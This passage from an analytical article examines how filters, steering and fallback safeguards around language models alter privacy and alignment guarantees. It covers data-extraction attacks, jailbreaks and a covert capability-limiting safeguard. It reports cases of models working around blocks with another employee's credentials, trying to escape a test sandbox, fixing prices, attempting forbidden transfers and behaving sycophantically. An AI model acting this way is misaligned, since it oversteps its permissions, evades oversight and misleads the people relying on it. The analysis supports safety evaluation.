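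Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that such leaks can be large in practice. They studied four parts that developers add around a model:

| Part | Purpose | What leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Removes duplicates or suspicious examples before training | Whether a given example was in the data |
| Input preprocessing | Splits text into the pieces that the model reads | The list of pieces, including some Reddit usernames |
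| Output filter | Blocks copies of training text | Whether a given text was in the data, and secret keys |
| Query filter | Detects attacks by comparing requests from all users | Whether another user had sent a given request |

The researchers put 1,000 secret cryptographic keys on the list of a memorization filter for GPT-Neo, an open language model, and recovered about 90% of them. GPT-Neo had never trained on the keys, so they leaked only through the filter. The attack took hundreds of thousands of queries. The researchers had planted the keys themselves, so the test doesn't show that anyone has lost real keys this way. They also studied the filter in Copilot, a real product, and inferred from its decisions that the model's training data probably ended in October 2021.

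A filter's decisions can also be better evidence of what a model trained on than the model's own output. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted passages a model had memorized from its training data and trained a new model on the rest. When they removed only exact matches, the new model could still complete up to 40% of the passages word for word. So a model that recites a passage may never have trained on it. An exact memorization filter is much more informative, because whether it blocks a passage depends directly on whether the passage is on its list.

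Removing duplicates from the training data happens before training, so it isn't a patch, but it can undermine differential privacy for the same reason. Debenedetti and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a set of images and then trained models with a differentially private method. The method's mathematics gave ε = 1, but their measurements showed that ε for the whole process was at least 7.5. When the calculated ε was 1.5 and 3, the actual ε was at least 17 and 22. One record can multiply a probability by at most 2.7 at ε = 1, and by at most about 1,800 at ε = 7.5.

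The proof for the training method was correct, but it applied to the dataset after duplicates were removed. In the experiment, one image in the original data determined whether 256 others stayed. Two datasets that originally differed in one image therefore differed in 256 when training began.

Debenedetti and colleagues recommend analyzing the whole system at once, from data collection to the final answer. For the image experiment, that would mean proving a privacy guarantee for the removal of duplicates and combining it with the one for training. They consider this an open problem for more complicated filters. They still advise developers to remove duplicates, because models memorize repeated text far more readily and leaving it in would cause worse leaks. For query filters, they found a direct conflict between privacy and security. A filter that examines each user separately reveals nothing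 about other users, but an attacker can evade it by spreading requests over several accounts.

### Near-copies

A memorization filter may not stop a model from leaking its training data, even apart from what the filter itself reveals. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) made this point early in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. At the time, no leading language model used differentially private training, because it made the generated text worse, so filters were an attractive substitute. Copilot's filter blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. It stopped a well-known function from the video game Quake, but not the same function with French variable names.

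The researchers then built a stricter filter, MemFree, which checks every new word before the model writes it. MemFree stores its list of forbidden sequences in a *Bloom filter*, a compact record that always detects listed sequences but occasionally flags unlisted ones. The models still produced near-copies by changing the spacing, the punctuation or a few words. In a separate test without a filter, counting near-copies as memorized as much as doubled the total, although Ippolito and colleagues warn that their measure of similarity can err in both directions. MemFree's guarantee covered only exact copies of listed sequences, which was narrower than the privacy people wanted from it.

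Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, tested MemFree again on two collections of news articles and compared it with their own method, BloomScrub. They measured the longest stretch that any answer copied from the original article:

| Protection | NewsSpan | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 characters | 314 characters |
| System prompt against copying | 542 | 575 |
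| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |

BloomScrub finds copied passages in a finished answer, has a model rewrite them and checks again. If a long quotation remains after several rounds, it can refuse to answer, which guarantees that no quotation above a chosen length appears in the output. The guarantee again covers only exact copies, and BloomScrub too must consult the texts it protects. If those texts are published news, its decisions reveal little more than which articles it protects, but if they are medical records, its decisions could reveal whose records they are.

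Commercial safeguards have also let long copies through. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, nearly word for word and without a jailbreak (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). With a jailbreak, they extracted 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most experiments with other books yielded no more than 10%. All four models are now old, so the figures don't describe current systems.

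These were deliberate attempts at extraction. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the output of three open models with their complete training data under other conditions. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 0.03% of outputs were long passages that matched training text in full. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the figure was 0.14% to 0.52%. In three of four combinations of model and training data, the models copied about as much or more with no prompt as they did with those openings. Most of that text was licenses, code and templates, which are usually public. The amount of copying is therefore a poor measure of privacy unless testers also check what the model copied.

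Developers can instead try to prevent memorization during training, so that no filter has to consult the data later. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) concludes that removing exact duplicates is not enough. The developers of the open Apertus models also left selected words out of the training calculation, so the models were never trained to predict every word of a passage. *Apertus* (2025) reports no word-for-word memorization of book passages that were inserted into the training data as a test, up to 128 times each. This is a measurement and not a proof, and it doesn't rule out near-copies or other leaks.

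### Why one transcript cannot show a leak

A ban on printing card numbers applies to each transcript separately, but secrecy depends on whether the output would have been different if the secret had been different. In the earlier example of a model guessing a patient's test result, a correct guess looks the same whether or not a filter blocks the wrong ones.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) made precise the distinction between properties of individual runs and properties of whole systems. An ordinary property, as Alpern and Schneider defined it, is a set of permitted runs. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted systems, so whether a run is acceptable can depend on which other runs are possible. Every policy on the flow of secret information that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty and not an ordinary property. A requirement on an average over all runs, such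 as mean response time, is also a hyperproperty.

Unlike an ordinary property, a hyperproperty can fail when runs are removed. Their example is a system with a secret bit h, which is either 0 or 1:

- Before: the system outputs 0, 1 or h, choosing among the three at random.
- After: a filter removes the first two choices, so the system always outputs h.

Before the change, the system can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret h is, so it satisfies the policy that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. After the change, it always outputs h, which violates the policy. Differential privacy is stricter because it also accounts for probabilities. If the three choices are equally likely, the original system outputs h two thirds of the time, so its output already reveals some information about h. If h is the private record, this corresponds to ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. After the change,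 no value of ε is large enough unless δ is 1.

Some secrecy policies survive the removal of runs. One is *observational determinism*, which requires that runs that look the same to an ordinary user at the start continue to look the same. Removing some runs cannot create a difference between those that remain. But in the theory a removed run leaves no trace, whereas a chatbot user sees a refusal. If whether the filter refuses depends on the secret, the user can see a difference that wasn't there before.

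Clarkson and Schneider also show that two runs are enough to expose a violation of observational determinism. Testers can look for one by running the patched system twice with only the secret changed and comparing everything the user sees, including refusals.

### What data does the filter read when it decides?

Databases that refuse to answer some questions have the same problem. Suppose a database refuses any question whose answer would reveal one person's exact score. A user learns that three people's scores add up to 15 and then asks for the highest score. If the highest score were above 5, the answer wouldn't show who had it, so the database would reply. A refusal therefore means that all three scores are 5.

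According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, "denials leak information". The solution they describe is to base the decision to refuse only on the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The user could then work out the decision without access to the data, so a refusal reveals nothing new.

A reader can apply the same test to a language model by asking what data the filter reads when it decides. The answer has to include any data that developers used to build the filter, since a classifier trained on private records can reveal something about them. Assuming that the model itself has a differential privacy guarantee for its training records, the answers lead to these results:

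| What the filter's decision depends on | Does the guarantee carry over? |
|---|---|
| The request, the answer or the model's activations, judged by rules made without the private records | Yes |
| A list of public texts, chosen without the private records | Yes, though users may learn what is on the list |
| Other users' requests | Yes for the training records, but the requests themselves may leak |
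| A classifier trained on the private records | Only in a weaker form, and only if the classifier has its own guarantee |
| The private training records, or a compressed copy of them | No, unless a new proof covers the model and the filter together |

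## Patches that change answers instead of blocking them

Differential privacy still holds when a patch changes the model's answers, because its proof covers anything a company later does with the weights, as long as it doesn't use the private records again. Few other results cover such a wide range of changes. The argument for keeping old results has as its first premise that the patch only withholds outputs. When a patch changes answers, that premise is false, and users receive text that nobody evaluated.

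A language model generates each word using probabilities that depend on all the text before it, including the system prompt. Tests run with system prompt s measure π(y | s, x), the probability of answer y to request x under that prompt. If the company replaces s with s′, these probabilities can change for every request, and the old measurements don't limit how much they change.

A steering vector changes the activations inside a model. To make one, developers can average the activations on texts that show some trait and subtract the average on texts that lack it. While the model runs, the software replaces the activations a at a chosen layer with a + cv, where v is the vector and c sets its strength. Every later layer then works from the altered activations. The vector may also carry other traits that happened to differ between the two sets of texts. Fine-tuning alters the weights by further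 training. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of weights, but the model uses them to compute every answer while they are switched on.

A small edit can have large effects. If an edit gives each word an independent 0.1% chance of coming out differently, a 1,000-word answer has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one changed word, and everything after the first change may differ too.

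Results that never depended on the changed part, such as a limit that the serving software enforces, still hold. A tested upper bound on the model's capabilities also holds under a new system prompt if the testers tried a thorough range of prompts, since they could have written that one themselves. It may not hold after steering or fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities that the testers' prompts did not.

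### Changes confined to a known region

Suppose a patch affects only requests in some region R. If the old system obeyed a rule on every request, the company needs new evidence only for R. An average over all requests can change by no more than R's share of them.

A company can confine any patch in this way, without describing R in words, by running a classifier on each request and applying the patch only when the classifier fires. It can then run the classifier on its old test requests, keep the results for those that don't trigger it, and repeat the other tests. In a long conversation or an agent's task, one altered answer affects all the later ones, so the company has to repeat any run in which the classifier fired even once.

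### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a patch of this kind. In its launch announcement, the company listed Fable's other classifiers and promised to tell users whenever one caused a fallback. It described this patch only in the system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage. The patch targeted the development of frontier language models, such as work on pretraining software, distributed training systems, or AI chip design.

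Fable would keep answering these requests instead of falling back to another model, and it would not notify the user. Anthropic would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", and expected minimal effects on the model's other behavior.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their requests (0.03/0.1). The share would be lower if they sent more than average, as AI developers may well do. Even so, a patch like this can change much of what a few customers receive while having little effect on an overall average.

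*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) drew attention to the passage on launch day. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, pointed out that a developer who got bad advice could not tell whether the model had made an error, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden limit had taken effect. Criticism spread within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it came from both open-model researchers and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

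By June 11, Anthropic had reversed the decision and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, so making it robust takes time. An invisible one could be targeted more narrowly and released quickly with very few false positives, the company said. It warned users to expect more false positives after the change. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had already been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

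Anthropic also revised the system card on June 11. According to the changelog, Anthropic removed a footnote about "the alignment properties of models with a prior version of these safeguards" because it was no longer relevant. *Alignment* means how well a model's own behavior matches what its developers intend. The footnote was in a passage about the risk that Claude might undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers, who were also the most likely to trigger the safeguard.

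The footnote concerned a gap in the evidence. In the launch announcement, Anthropic inferred that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to that of Mythos 5 because "they are the same underlying model". That inference fails while steering or extra weights are active, because the model then computes something different. The inference is much stronger with fallback, because the system card describes Fable's behavior as generally a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, and Anthropic had tested both models. It had also audited Fable with its safeguards on.

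The hidden safeguard was meant to weaken one skill, but early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with behavior that Anthropic described as apparent distress. Anthropic needed new measurements to learn whether the final version had the same problems. It tracked signs of distress and found no increase in the version it launched.

### For and against hiding a safeguard

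The best technical reason for secrecy is that it deprives attackers of feedback. Automated jailbreak methods try many prompts and build on those that get through. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a UK AISI method that defeated Anthropic's classifiers when its only feedback was whether they flagged each prompt. A slightly worse answer gives an attacker much less information. Narrow targeting also benefits ordinary users, since fewer of them lose access to the stronger model by mistake.

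But a user who can't see a false positive can't report it, so the company loses complaints that would help it correct the classifier. The safeguard could also grow without anyone outside the company noticing. The same essay asks why, if secrecy works better, Anthropic did not use it against hackers, where the stakes seem higher. Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether secrecy would work at all. One expected a state-backed laboratory to learn to recognize weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the full-strength answers has nothing to compare the weakened ones with.

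Secrecy also interferes with outside evaluation. Vals AI could score Fable 5 with and without the tasks on which a fallback model took part because the system reported each fallback, but nobody outside Anthropic could have identified the runs that a hidden safeguard had weakened.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* draws a more general lesson about model specs, the documents AI companies publish to set out how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's spec, Claude's constitution, asks Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". *Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming. Anthropic could train the weights to meet that standard perfectly and still deploy a system that breaks it.

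Forethought therefore wants companies either to apply the same standard to every deployed configuration or to publish a "system spec" covering the whole system. It also proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed changes that take effect only under certain conditions. Such changes are easier to hide than changes to training. A company can add or remove them quickly and aim them at one political party or even one person, and governments might demand them. Forethought concedes that pledges give rather weak protection and hopes that third parties will eventually verify them.

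Anthropic disclosed its safeguard in a 319-page document but not in the launch announcement. Forethought's argument does not depend on whether that disclosure was adequate. A spec for the weights does not cover what a company does to them while they run. A promise about the system would cover this, if someone could check it.

### Fixes in the system prompt

Anthropic openly used the system prompt to correct faults that it found in Fable 5 before launch. Fable's higher score on claude.ai in conversations about suicide and self-harm came from such a fix. The system card gives comparable figures for other models and for child safety:

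| Conversations handled appropriately | Self-harm, API | Self-harm, claude.ai | Child safety, API | Child safety, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% | 89% | 96% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% | 92% | 85% |

On self-harm, Fable 5 scored lowest of the three models on the API, without a system prompt, and highest on claude.ai, with one. Chance could explain the order on the API, but it doesn't explain Fable 5's lead over Sonnet 4.6 on claude.ai. On child safety, Sonnet 4.6 did worse on claude.ai than on the API, by slightly more than the margins of error explain. So a model's score and rank may not carry over to a new prompt, and the new prompt can make the score better or worse.

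The prompt also corrected some faults more than others. It made Fable less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm, a practice clinicians dispute, and less likely to introduce a diagnosis the user had not mentioned. It only partly reduced the model's tendency to endorse avoiding professional help. Anthropic found that the prompt had less effect on the model's validation of self-harm as a way of coping, and is considering a correction in training.

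Refusals of harmless requests also rose on subjects other than self-harm. Across all subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless but sensitive requests on the API and 0.49% on claude.ai.

A correction in the prompt also applies only where that prompt is used. Fable's instructions on claude.ai direct people with eating disorders to a working helpline instead of one that has closed. Anthropic warns that the model on the API may still recommend the closed one. Developers who build on the API have to make the correction themselves.

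### A word limit in Claude Code

A prompt edit can also damage something it was never meant to affect. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic tried to make the model in Claude Code, its programming tool, less wordy by adding an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had found no regression. But combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the model's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20. It had affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

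Anthropic's brief account does not make clear why a limit on prose would harm code. One plausible reason is that a model's notes between steps become part of its input for later steps, so shorter notes give it less information to work with.

The edit was the last of three changes to Claude Code with overlapping effects, after a change to the default amount of reasoning and a caching bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that each change reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. The API and the weights were unaffected. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first did not reproduce the problems in its own use of the tool or in its tests.

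### Grok's instructions in July 2025

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to users on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. In an apology on July 12, xAI blamed an update to code outside the underlying language model. According to the company, the update was active for about 16 hours and restored old instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post being answered. xAI said this had led Grok to echo extremist posts, and it removed the code.

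If this account is right, evaluating the same weights under the previous instructions would not have revealed the fault. But the account comes from the company responsible, and the weights matter even if every detail is correct. A model with different training might not have followed an instruction to match an extremist's tone. Testing the deployed model with hostile or careless system prompts before the update could have measured how well it resisted such instructions.

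### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known regression came from an update on April 25, 2025 to the weights of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap that could reduce the problem before a rollback was complete. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model.

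OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Willison quoted the company as saying that its offline evaluations, which are run before real users see a model, "generally looked good". The instructions for human testers focused on tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of these testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because of good results from A/B tests. An A/B test gives some users the old version and others the new one, then compares their reactions.

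Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The A/B tests were also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because they measured whether users liked the answers, and a sycophantic model gives people answers they like. Repeating all the old tests would not have helped either, because none of them measured sycophancy well.

OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations worsened the sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Testing the new weights without memory would have missed those cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes plans to change training and system prompts, expand user testing before deployment and widen the set of evaluations.

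### Repairing a network with a proof

For much smaller neural networks, researchers can change particular answers and prove that the change works. Many of these networks are built from *ReLU* units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The input space therefore divides into regions. Within each region, the same units output zero, so the whole network computes one linear function of its input.

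Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change to one layer's weights that corrects a given set of answers. Changing weights can switch later units on or off, which makes the effect hard to calculate. Their solution is to run two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are on, and the edited copy uses those settings to compute the answer. A change Δ to the chosen layer then changes the output for input x by exactly

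J(x)Δ,

where J(x) is a matrix that depends only on the original network.

A requirement such as "this photo must score higher as a dog than as a cat" becomes a linear inequality in Δ. Linear programming then finds the smallest Δ that meets all the requirements, or proves that no change to that layer can. The method can also cover infinitely many inputs, because the output within each linear region takes its extreme values at the corners, so only the corners need checking.

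The proof covers only the inputs on the list. On any other input, the output also changes by J(x)Δ, which is rarely zero. Suppose a network must never output more than 10 for inputs between 2 and 3, but it computes 4x there and reaches 12. If its last step multiplies by 4, the smallest sufficient change reduces that weight to 3⅓. This meets the limit but also shrinks the output by a sixth for every other input. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the accuracy lost on other inputs *drawdown*. They had to measure it, and it varied with the layer they edited.

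REASSURE, a method that Fu and Li (2022) introduced in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, confines the change. It leaves the original network f alone and adds a small patch network h, so that the new output is f(x) + h(x). In simplified form,

h(x) = max(0, p(x) + Kg(x) − K) − max(0, −p(x) + Kg(x) − K).

Here p is the linear correction for the faulty region, and K is an upper bound on |p|. The function g equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 within a thin margin around it. Inside the region, the formula reduces to max(0, p) − max(0, −p), which equals p. Where g is 0, neither p − K nor −p − K can be positive, so h is 0 and the network gives its original answer.

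In the example, the correction can be p(x) = 4 − 2x. The repaired network then computes 2x + 4 between 2 and 3, which rises from 8 to 10. No repair could have a smaller maximum change, because the output at 3 has to fall from 12 to 10. At 3.1, beyond the margin, the network's output is unchanged and may be well over 10. If the limit should have applied there too, the engineer has to repair that region separately.

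Fu and Li reported much smaller side effects than with methods that edit weights. However, a repair does not fix errors on similar inputs outside the repaired region. Large networks have so many regions that two photos of the same dog will usually fall in different ones.

### Larger models

Later methods handle bigger networks. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that repairs larger image classifiers without needing two copies. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) extends provable editing to a version of the early language model BERT that classifies the sentiment of sentences. The guarantee covers small numerical changes to the input, which is far from covering every way of phrasing a request to a chatbot.

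Methods for editing text-generating models have mostly relied on measurement. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, rewrote single facts by changing the weights of one layer. They checked that neighboring facts stayed the same on samples of related prompts, but did not prove this for all prompts.

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method designed to limit which inputs an edit affects. It stores each correction with the activations that should trigger it. At one layer, the software compares the current activations with the stored ones and substitutes the correction only if they are close enough. Otherwise, the model computes exactly what it did before the edit.

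This gives a language model a known region like the one a classifier in front of a patch provides. A developer can't describe in words which requests will match, but can run the old tests to see which ones do. The guarantee doesn't cover the quality of the new answers to those that match, so the developer has to evaluate the model on them again.

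## Findings about how the model itself behaves

Steering and fine-tuning can change how a model tends to act. A blocking filter leaves the weights alone and changes only which of the model's actions take effect. An *alignment assessment* is a set of tests of whether a model deceives people, misuses its access to tools and data, or helps users do harm. Adding a filter can change the assessment's findings about what users receive, but not its findings about the weights.

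### Tendency and outcome

A model's *tendency* to break a rule is how often it attempts to do so in a given kind of situation. The *outcome* is what happens after the filters have acted. As with harmful answers, the rate of completed violations is the rate of attempts multiplied by the filter's miss rate. An agent that attempts violations in 10% of tasks behind a filter with a 1% miss rate completes them in 0.1% of tasks, as does an unfiltered agent that attempts them in 0.1% of tasks. Customers of the two agents are equally safe while the filter works, but if someone removes or defeats it, the first agent will complete violations a hundred times as often as the second.

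A finding about how the bare model tends to behave also applies to the same weights behind a filter, at least in the situations that testers covered. Anthropic relies on this when it infers Fable 5's alignment from Mythos 5's. However, a low rate of completed violations in the deployed system does not show that the underlying model rarely attempts them.

Sometimes a filter makes the outcome worse than the model's own behavior would. Suppose an agent reports that a program passed its tests, then adds that it skipped the security checks and explains why. If a cybersecurity filter cuts the report off before the second part, the user is misled, even though the full report was honest.

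When no filter acts, the deployed system does what the model tends to do. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had Fable 5 run vending machines in competition with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic notes that no part of the test triggered a fallback, so the results also describe Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. It called this "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and did it anyway. Fable's classifiers are designed to detect hacking, weapons and similar subjects, so they don't protect against an agent that cheats in ordinary business.

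### The audits of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic's main evidence about conduct is an automated audit. A language model called the *investigator* receives a short description of a scenario and tries to draw out a certain behavior. It can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results and rewind the conversation to try something else. In some scenarios, the tested model works on a real but isolated computer. Another language model, the *judge*, then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, most of them from 1 to 10.

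For the June 2026 release, Anthropic wrote about 1,450 scenarios and gave each to two investigators, for about 2,900 investigations per model. The scenarios covered misuse by users, deception, reckless use of tools and harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. Mythos 5 cooperated with misuse about as much as Opus 4.8 and substantially less than Sonnet 4.6. It rarely did anything concerning on its own initiative, but it was slightly more reckless with tools than Opus 4.8.

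All of these results describe the model without its safeguards. Anthropic said it reported few results for Fable 5 because its alignment assessment covers the model, not the products around it. It also included a smaller audit with the safeguards on, in which the investigator probed Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, each behind the classifiers in use in early June. Three months later, Anthropic ran a similar pair of audits for the 5.1 models.

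| Audit | Configuration | Investigations per model | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, main | Mythos 5 without safeguards | about 2,900 | Misuse and the model's own conduct |
| June, safeguards on | Fable 5 with classifiers and fallback | about 440 | Misuse only, at most 50 investigator actions |
| September, main | Mythos 5.1 without safeguards | about 4,100 | Misuse and the model's own conduct |
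| September, safeguards on | Fable 5.1 with classifiers and fallback; Mythos 5.1 with all but the cybersecurity classifiers and no fallback | about 720 | Conversations only, with simulated tools |

In the June audit with safeguards on, Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse than the other two models. This difference probably comes from the classifiers rather than the weights, because Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had performed about equally without safeguards. In more than half of the conversations, requests to Fable fell back to an Opus model, so a large part of the evidence about "Fable 5" is about how Opus behaves after the fallback.

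The size of the classifiers' effect is unknown. Anthropic did not report a score for Mythos 5 on the same 440 investigations, and scores from the two June audits are not comparable because they depend on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models under the same test.

The smaller audit did not test whether Fable 5 deceives users, acts recklessly or exceeds its permissions when classifiers may interrupt it. Fifty actions may also be too few for a patient attacker, who can spend days on one target. Because flagged requests always went to Opus, the audit does not cover API developers who have not enabled a fallback and whose programs receive a refusal.

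### Fallback to a less aligned model

The September audit covered more kinds of conduct, and its results were less favorable to fallback. Anthropic found that fallback caused minor regressions on several dimensions, because the model that took over sometimes behaved worse than Fable 5.1 would have. The company had seen the same effect with Opus 5.

The regressions probably came mostly from blocked cybersecurity requests, which went to Opus 4.8. That model had scored about the same as Mythos 5, which did worse than Mythos 5.1. Blocked requests about biology or AI research went to Opus 5, which Anthropic had described as its most aligned model so far and which scored slightly better than Mythos 5.1 on overall misaligned behavior.

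The effect can be estimated in the same way as the loss on a benchmark. If the main model misbehaves in a share a of the turns it handles, the fallback model in a share b, and the fallback model handles a share f of all turns, the whole system misbehaves in

(1 − f) × a + f × b

of turns. With invented rates of a = 1%, b = 3% and f = 20%, the result is 1.4%. The system can never be worse than the worse of its two models, provided that the company measured each on the kind of turn it actually handles and that the handover itself changes nothing.

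A higher score for misbehavior does not always mean more harm. Anthropic points out that the fallback model is also less capable, so its help is less useful to an attacker. When scores are this low, they mostly reflect whether a model is willing to give slight help, not how dangerous that help is. The audit also showed that the cybersecurity classifiers were working, since Mythos 5.1, which ran without them, scored slightly higher for helping with forbidden hacking.

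Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that most Claude applications still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. The September result doesn't show how much this matters for Fable 5.2, because one of the two models in each pairing has changed. If the main model becomes better aligned while the fallback stays the same, the alignment gap between them grows.

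Readers of these assessments can easily overlook the fallback model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, refers to both Fable and Mythos as Mythos unless a difference between them matters. This is sensible for findings about the weights, but a customer whose request triggers a classifier gets a response from Opus.

### Attempted and completed violations

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured tendency and outcome separately. They built a simulated bank in which a model could transfer money. The rules forbade any transfer above $1,000 and also forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same requests in three settings:

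- with no tools, so that the model could only reply in text
- with tools, in a bank that recorded violations but let them go through
- with tools, in a bank that blocked violations

Some requests were plain, and others added a complication, such as a claim of special authority or an emergency. None was an attack. For runs with tools, the table gives the share in which the model broke the rules or tried to.

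| Request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. Testers who saw only its text would have wrongly concluded that it would respect the limit when given a payment tool. Mistral 7B did suggest violations in text, in up to 18% of cases for two kinds of request.

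Yu and colleagues report that, for requests that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. They correctly conclude that counting only outcomes underestimates the risk, but the gap between the figures may come from how they counted. They ran 50 scenarios of each kind in each setting, and 41% of 50 is 20.5, which is not a whole number of runs. The figures fit if both are shares of the 100 runs with tools, half of which took place in the blocking bank. In that case, the model attempted a violation in 41 of 50 runs in each bank, and completed violations are half as common only because one bank blocked them.

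On the plain requests, Llama 3.1 tried to break the rules in 63% of runs and Mistral 7B in none. If the bank blocked every violation, both models would have a perfect record. An evaluator who looked only at completed transfers could not tell which model followed the rule and which depended on the block, and so would not know which to trust with a new tool that had no block yet.

Both models are far weaker than Mythos 5, and the study covers a single task, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The method applies to any agent whose actions pass through a filter, because the company can log what the agent tried to do as well as what it did.

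### How agents react to a block

Yu and colleagues gave the models identical observations in both banks so that being stopped could not cause any difference in behavior. In most real products, the agent finds out it was stopped because a refusal or an error message is added to its input. Tests of the bare model contain no such messages, so they did not measure what the model does after receiving one. This makes the argument's third premise doubtful.

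Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in 2% of tasks and the filter misses 1% of attempts, which would give completed violations in 0.02% of tasks. Now suppose that after a block the agent tries another route 30% of the time, and that the filter misses 40% of these second attempts because it was built for the obvious route. The rate becomes

2% × (1% + 99% × 30% × 40%) ≈ 0.26%,

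about 13 times the original estimate. It is still far below 2%, so the filter helps.

False positives can cause violations that the model would never have committed without the filter. If the filter wrongly blocks a harmless step in 1% of tasks, and the agent gets around the block without permission in 5% of those cases, 0.05% of all tasks end in a new violation. If the agent almost never misbehaves without the filter, adding it increases the total number of violations.

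Agents do sometimes work around blocks. In one session of Anthropic's main June audit, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change and found the usual tool blocked for security reasons. It completed the task with another employee's credentials, after remarking in its reasoning that this was "ethically questionable". In fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored during internal use of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. Most monitored responses presumably never met a block, so the rate per block could be much higher.

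Tasks that cannot be done within the rules seem especially likely to provoke such behavior. In the September audit, Mythos 5.1 sometimes tried to escape its isolated test computer when it had no other way to complete a task, but it never succeeded. It tried this about as often as Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5. A filter can make an ordinary task impossible, and Anthropic says its audit does not cover impossible tasks well enough.

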